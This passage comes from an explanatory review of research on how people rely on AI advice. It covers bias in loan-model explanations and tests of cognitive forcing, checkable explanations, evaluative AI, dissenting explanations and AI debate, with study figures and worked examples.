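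When the chart included gender, people were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. When it showed the university instead, they were not significantly more likely to do so. In both versions, people with the chart accepted fewer women than people without one, so neither noticing the bias nor hiding gender protected women. The chart also improved accuracy, so a bank that looked only at accuracy would have considered it a success, but the improvement was partly due to the difference between men and women that the researchers had built into the data.

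Participants then learned that the AI approved women at only about 65% of the rate for men. Some of those in the university version also saw which universities were associated with women. Those who had both pieces of information and the chart accepted more women and became more aware of the unfairness. Without the chart, the same information made people more aware of the unfairness but did not significantly change the balance of their decisions. This suggests that people need to know both that a model disadvantages a group and how it does so in the case before them. But everyone received some warning between the two rounds, so practice, or a guess about what the researchers wanted, may have contributed to the change.

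Schoeffer and colleagues provide further evidence against treating the absence of gender as a sign of fairness. Their two models made identical errors, yet people considered the one with job-related highlights fairer and made more stereotyped decisions with it. A company could exploit this by choosing an explanation that omits the sensitive words. The researchers also cite real cases in which letting a model use a protected attribute made a disadvantaged group better off.

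Hiding information from people can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Green and Chen cite research on "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Some employers then overestimated how many Black applicants had a record, which increased racial discrimination. This evidence is indirect because the rules hide criminal records, not race, but it shows that people may fill gaps in their information with stereotypes.

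The evidence against relying on hidden attributes to prevent discrimination is stronger than the evidence for showing them. Telling users how a model treats whole groups seems more promising than highlighting "she" in one woman's biography, although only the experiment by Goyal and colleagues directly supports this.

Liu and colleagues warned in 2021 that interactive explanations may reinforce human biases, but the experiments above tested only static explanations or scores with no explanation, not what-if editing or a chat. What-if editing should make it easy to catch a model that uses sex directly, because the officer can change "female" to "male" and see whether the prediction flips. If the model uses the university instead, the prediction stays the same, and she may conclude that the model treats women fairly. To find the bias, she would have to think of changing the university and know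 which universities mostly women attend.

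## Which changes to the interface reduce misplaced reliance?

A loan officer can see every kind of explanation and still follow the model when it is wrong. Some researchers have therefore tested four main ways to change how people use an AI's advice.

| Approach | What the loan officer would see | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | A step she must complete before acting on the prediction, such as deciding first, waiting or answering a question | Time and effort on every case |
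| Cheaper checking | An explanation that makes mistakes easy to spot | Little, but not every task allows it |
| Evaluative support | No recommendation, only evidence for and against the decision she is considering | The work of weighing the evidence herself |
| Opposing explanations | One argument that the applicant will repay and another that she will default | More reading, and no simple answer |

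Any of these interface changes could reduce overreliance just by making users more suspicious of the AI in general, so an experiment also has to measure how users respond when the AI is right.

### Deciding first or waiting

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely think through each explanation and instead follow a general rule about whether to trust the AI.

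The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and a static explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The researchers combined the three forcing designs because they did not differ significantly.

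The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove. The third row is an approximate calculation from the published averages.

| Measure | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

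Forcing seems to have improved people's judgement, not just made them more suspicious of the AI. They gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right. If they had only ignored the AI more often and worked alone, the same gain would have come with a loss of about 15 points.

Overall accuracy still hardly changed. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on its right suggestions cancelled most of the gain on its wrong ones. At these rates, forcing would improve accuracy if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time, and reduce it if the AI were right more often. That threshold is rough because the five-point loss is uncertain. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, accuracy was 33% with forcing and 35% without, which was not a significant difference.

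People who worked without AI did much better on the questions it got wrong than people who saw its suggestions. Cognitive forcing closed less than half of that gap.

### Who benefits, and who objects?

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. In the upper half, overreliance fell from 77% to 57% with forcing. In the lower half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups, since people in the upper half already did better.

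The evidence for this concern is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient rose by 21 percentage points in the upper half and 17 in the lower half, and both increases were significant. The upper half clearly gained more only on the full task. The researchers analysed each half separately and did not report a test of the difference between them.

Forcing did not significantly reduce people's willingness to use the system (3.62 on a five-point scale with forcing, 3.78 without) or their trust in it (3.72 with, 3.91 without), although they found the forcing designs more complex. The objections came mainly from people who enjoy mental effort. They trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less, even though they had benefited from them.

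Making people decide before they see the AI's prediction is also a limited remedy, because most experiments on appropriate reliance already do this. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, users of the scripted chat decided first and still followed most of the wrong predictions. The steered chat's extra prompts made no significant difference.

Forcing has also failed in at least one professional setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The designs did particularly badly among people with a low need for cognition.

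### Asking questions about the AI's answer

A question can direct people's attention, while a delay only gives them time to think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two kinds of question with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews.

For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any questions their group received, and rated it again. One group picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption the AI might have made. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans: a wrong step, a missing step or some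 irrelevant steps.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants considered the what-if question more helpful. Unlike what-if editing, the what-if question changed nothing on the screen, so people had to imagine the result and got no feedback on whether they were right.

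The experiment provides little evidence about whether the question also made people reject good work, because only two plans had no planted error, and one of those was for a short warm-up task.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared a wider range of designs. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support:

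- a written explanation
- a visual explanation that highlighted parts of the picture
- the AI's confidence level, with an estimate of the participant's own performance
- a request to rate their own confidence and guess the AI's
- questions written by the AI to make them reflect
- a chart comparing their past performance with the AI's

The published counts suggest that people were poor at judging the AI's suggestions. They corrected their answer in 200 of the 481 cases (42%) where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and gave up their answer in 94 of the 203 cases (46%) where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

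It is harder to tell which kind of support helped, because the paper contradicts itself. Written explanations improved accuracy according to the abstract, but visual ones did according to the results section. In the text, the AI's questions significantly reduced trust, but in the table, the performance chart did. According to one passage, the questions helped people follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, but the opposite is reported in another. Confidence levels improved accuracy in every account (p = .004).

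Even that result needs confirmation. Each group had only 18 people, and the support always came on their third look at a question. No group took a third look without support, so extra time to think may explain some of the improvement. Chen, Luo and Sra also classify confidence levels as cognitive forcing, although showing them doesn't require users to do anything. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the ordinary designs that forcing was meant to improve on included a note about the AI's confidence, which made no significant difference.

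### Making mistakes cheap to spot

Cognitive forcing is based on the assumption that people have to be pushed to think. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people choose, not always consciously, whether checking the AI's answer is worth the effort. Many explanations fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task.

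Suppose, for example, that a person is looking for the exit from a maze, and an AI suggests the right one 80% of the time. A right answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing. Following the AI takes no effort and earns 8 points on average. Solving the maze alone or checking the AI's explanation always leads to the right answer, but earns 10 points minus the effort, also measured in points.

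| Situation | Effort: alone / checking | Follow the AI | Solve it alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 1 / 1 | 8 | **9** | **9** |
| Hard maze, explanation hard to read | 6 / 5 | **8** | 4 | 5 |
| Hard maze, explanation easy to read | 6 / 1 | 8 | 4 | **9** |
| Hard maze, explanation hard to read, right answer worth 40 | 6 / 5 | 32 | 34 | **35** |

In the easy maze, the explanation makes no difference because people can do the work anyway. In the second row, checking takes less effort than solving the maze, but following the AI is still the better choice. An explanation therefore has to do more than make checking easier than doing the task alone. In this example, checking is better than following the AI only if it takes less effort than the chance that the AI is wrong multiplied by the value of a right answer. This limit is 2 points (0.2 × 10) in the first three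 rows and 8 points in the last.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants chose between four exits from a maze, with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The results mostly fitted the account:

- Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium ones.
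- Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check, and people who received them overrelied about as much as people with no explanation.
- People overrelied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.

In the large mazes, highlighting also made people more accurate overall. That result was exploratory, but it is consistent with people catching the AI's mistakes rather than rejecting its suggestions in general. *AI Watchdog* describes a related finding that partial solutions from an AI reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it further. Partial solutions may make people think, but they also give people less to check.

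A highlighted route is an unusually good explanation because the user can verify the answer from it. Nothing on a loan officer's screen can prove that an applicant will repay. A feature importance chart may be quick to read, but it shows her only how the model reached its prediction. The simulated AI's explanations also always revealed its mistakes, whereas a real system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

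This approach is therefore most promising when part of the answer can be checked, such as a sum, a quotation or a clash between two appointments. Even then, the check must take very little effort. PaperTrail linked each claim in an answer to its evidence and lowered people's trust, but it did not significantly change how much of the AI's text they kept.

### Evidence without a recommendation

If people follow recommendations too readily, a system could stop recommending answers. Miller proposed this approach, called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user chooses a hypothesis, and the system provides evidence for and against it. The system may also help rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user decides what to explore.

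The loan officer might start with the idea that an applicant will default. The system would show her that the missing credit history supports this idea and that the steady job counts against it. She could then ask for the evidence on repayment. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a similar tool for pictures of skin, which shows the evidence for and against each possible cancer diagnosis.

That tool calculates the "weight of evidence", which measures how much more common a piece of evidence is when a hypothesis is true than when it is false:

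weight of evidence = ln (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose 30% of past defaulters had no credit history, compared with 10% of people who repaid. A missing history then has a weight of ln 3, or 1.10, in favour of default. If 40% of defaulters and 80% of people who repaid had a steady job, a steady job has a weight of ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the two facts are unrelated within each group, the officer can add the weights to get 0.41, which multiplies the odds of default by 1.5.

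On balance, this evidence favours default, but the applicant will still probably repay. If 20% of all applicants default, the evidence raises the odds of default from 1:4 to 1.5:4, which is a 27% chance. The weights leave out how common default is, so an officer who follows whichever side has more weight could refuse many people who would have repaid.

Tests of evaluative support have produced conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of support: evidence for and against a hypothesis, a recommendation, and an explanation without a recommendation. Showing evidence for and against a hypothesis led to more accurate decisions and less reliance than either alternative, but slightly more underreliance than the recommendation. Since accuracy rose, people must have done more than reject advice indiscriminately, but they did reject some good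 advice.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in performance. Everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer to decide, and many engaged with it only superficially. The results also suggest that people let the system do some of their thinking. Removing the recommendation doesn't prevent this, because a user can treat the side with more evidence as the recommendation.

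According to the experiment's own discussion, the result may be due to weaknesses in the AI system and in how it presented the evidence, and further tests should involve experts and higher stakes. These factors may explain why the results differ, but so far evaluative support has had one encouraging test and one discouraging one.

### Showing the case against the AI

A milder change is to keep the AI's recommendation and add an argument against it. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) tested this on the task of recognising deceptive reviews. People can't check directly whether a review is honest, so an explanation can't let them verify the answer as the highlighted route did in the maze.

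The software produces a dissenting explanation by finding a second model that disagrees with the first about a particular case and explaining the second model's prediction. These explanations reduced overreliance, but the study used a single task and reviews that were difficult for the first model. When a model is often wrong, an argument against it will often be right, and people can do well by doubting the model more in general. The result may not hold for a model that makes few mistakes.

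Debate takes the idea further by giving each side its own advocate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who already have strong beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

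In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false, both citing sources. In the comparison sessions, a single copy argued for one side, chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Participants gave an answer before and after three rounds, during which they could ask questions.

The last two rows of the table come partly from calculations based on the published percentages.

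| Share of sessions | Mainstream, debate | Mainstream, one adviser | Sceptical, debate | Sceptical, one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 64.2% | 63.4% | 62.0% | 59.3% |
| Right at the end | 71.1% | 56.0% | 69.0% | 64.3% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15.5% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 8.6% | 22.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped people with mainstream beliefs the most. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with a single adviser. Sceptics' final accuracy was 4.7 points higher, which is not a significant difference (p = .2). With debate, both groups improved on their own first answers by about seven points. The difference between debate and the single adviser was larger for people with mainstream beliefs because the single adviser misled them more often.

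When the single adviser was wrong, people with mainstream views ended up with the right answer in 29% of sessions, compared with 47% for sceptics. When it was right, the figures were 86% and 82%. Sceptics seem to have been harder to mislead, but the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that debate's advantage depended on belief (p = .13).

Unlike the other approaches, debate can't reduce errors just by making people reject more advice, since rejecting one side means accepting the other. More than 60% of the changes people made after a debate were for the better. If they had changed answers at random, most changes would have been for the worse, because most of their first answers were right. This suggests that the arguments helped people tell which side was correct.

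Debate mainly kept people from abandoning right answers. It did less for people who were confident in a wrong answer, who corrected it in 33% of cases, compared with 62% for people with low confidence. Confident people corrected their mistakes slightly more often with a single adviser (42%), but the difference was not significant.

The comparison also favours debate because the adviser it was tested against was wrong half the time, which is useful for research but would make a poor product. If people responded to a better adviser in the same way, one that was right in about 70% of cases would match debate's 70% accuracy. With a more accurate assistant, hearing both sides could make decisions worse, because the second side would usually be arguing for the wrong answer. The experiment also had no group that only read the sources, so it can't show how much the debate itself contributed.

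### Would the effects survive repeated use?

None of these experiments followed people at work for weeks. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took about 15 minutes. Chen, Luo and Sra acknowledge that reliance may change as people get to know a system.

Some of the effects will probably fade with repeated use, though this is a prediction from ordinary experience, not a research finding. An officer who has to wait 30 seconds for each prediction may think about the application the first few times and later use the time to answer emails. If she must decide first, she can enter whatever comes to mind and change it when the prediction appears. She may also start answering questions about the AI's assumptions without thinking about them.

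The length of a debate is a more immediate obstacle. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment took about 11 minutes each, so an officer with 30 applications a day would spend about five and a half hours on debates. A bank might accept debates this long for a few difficult cases, but not for every application.

The benefit of making checking easier should last longer, since it saves people effort instead of adding to it. But the cost-benefit account implies that people will check less as an AI improves. In the maze example, checking was worthwhile if it took less than 2 points of effort. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the limit would fall to half a point, and people would do better to ignore even the easy explanation. They would then miss the AI's few remaining mistakes. Ignoring the explanation is sensible if a mistake loses only a few points, but a loan officer may not bear all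 the harm of refusing an applicant who would have repaid.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to change the decision for the better, which would reduce the annoyance and the loss of good advice. They propose using the AI's uncertainty as one of the signs to identify those cases. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, however, the model was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions, so a system that relied on uncertainty alone would not have used forcing for either of them.
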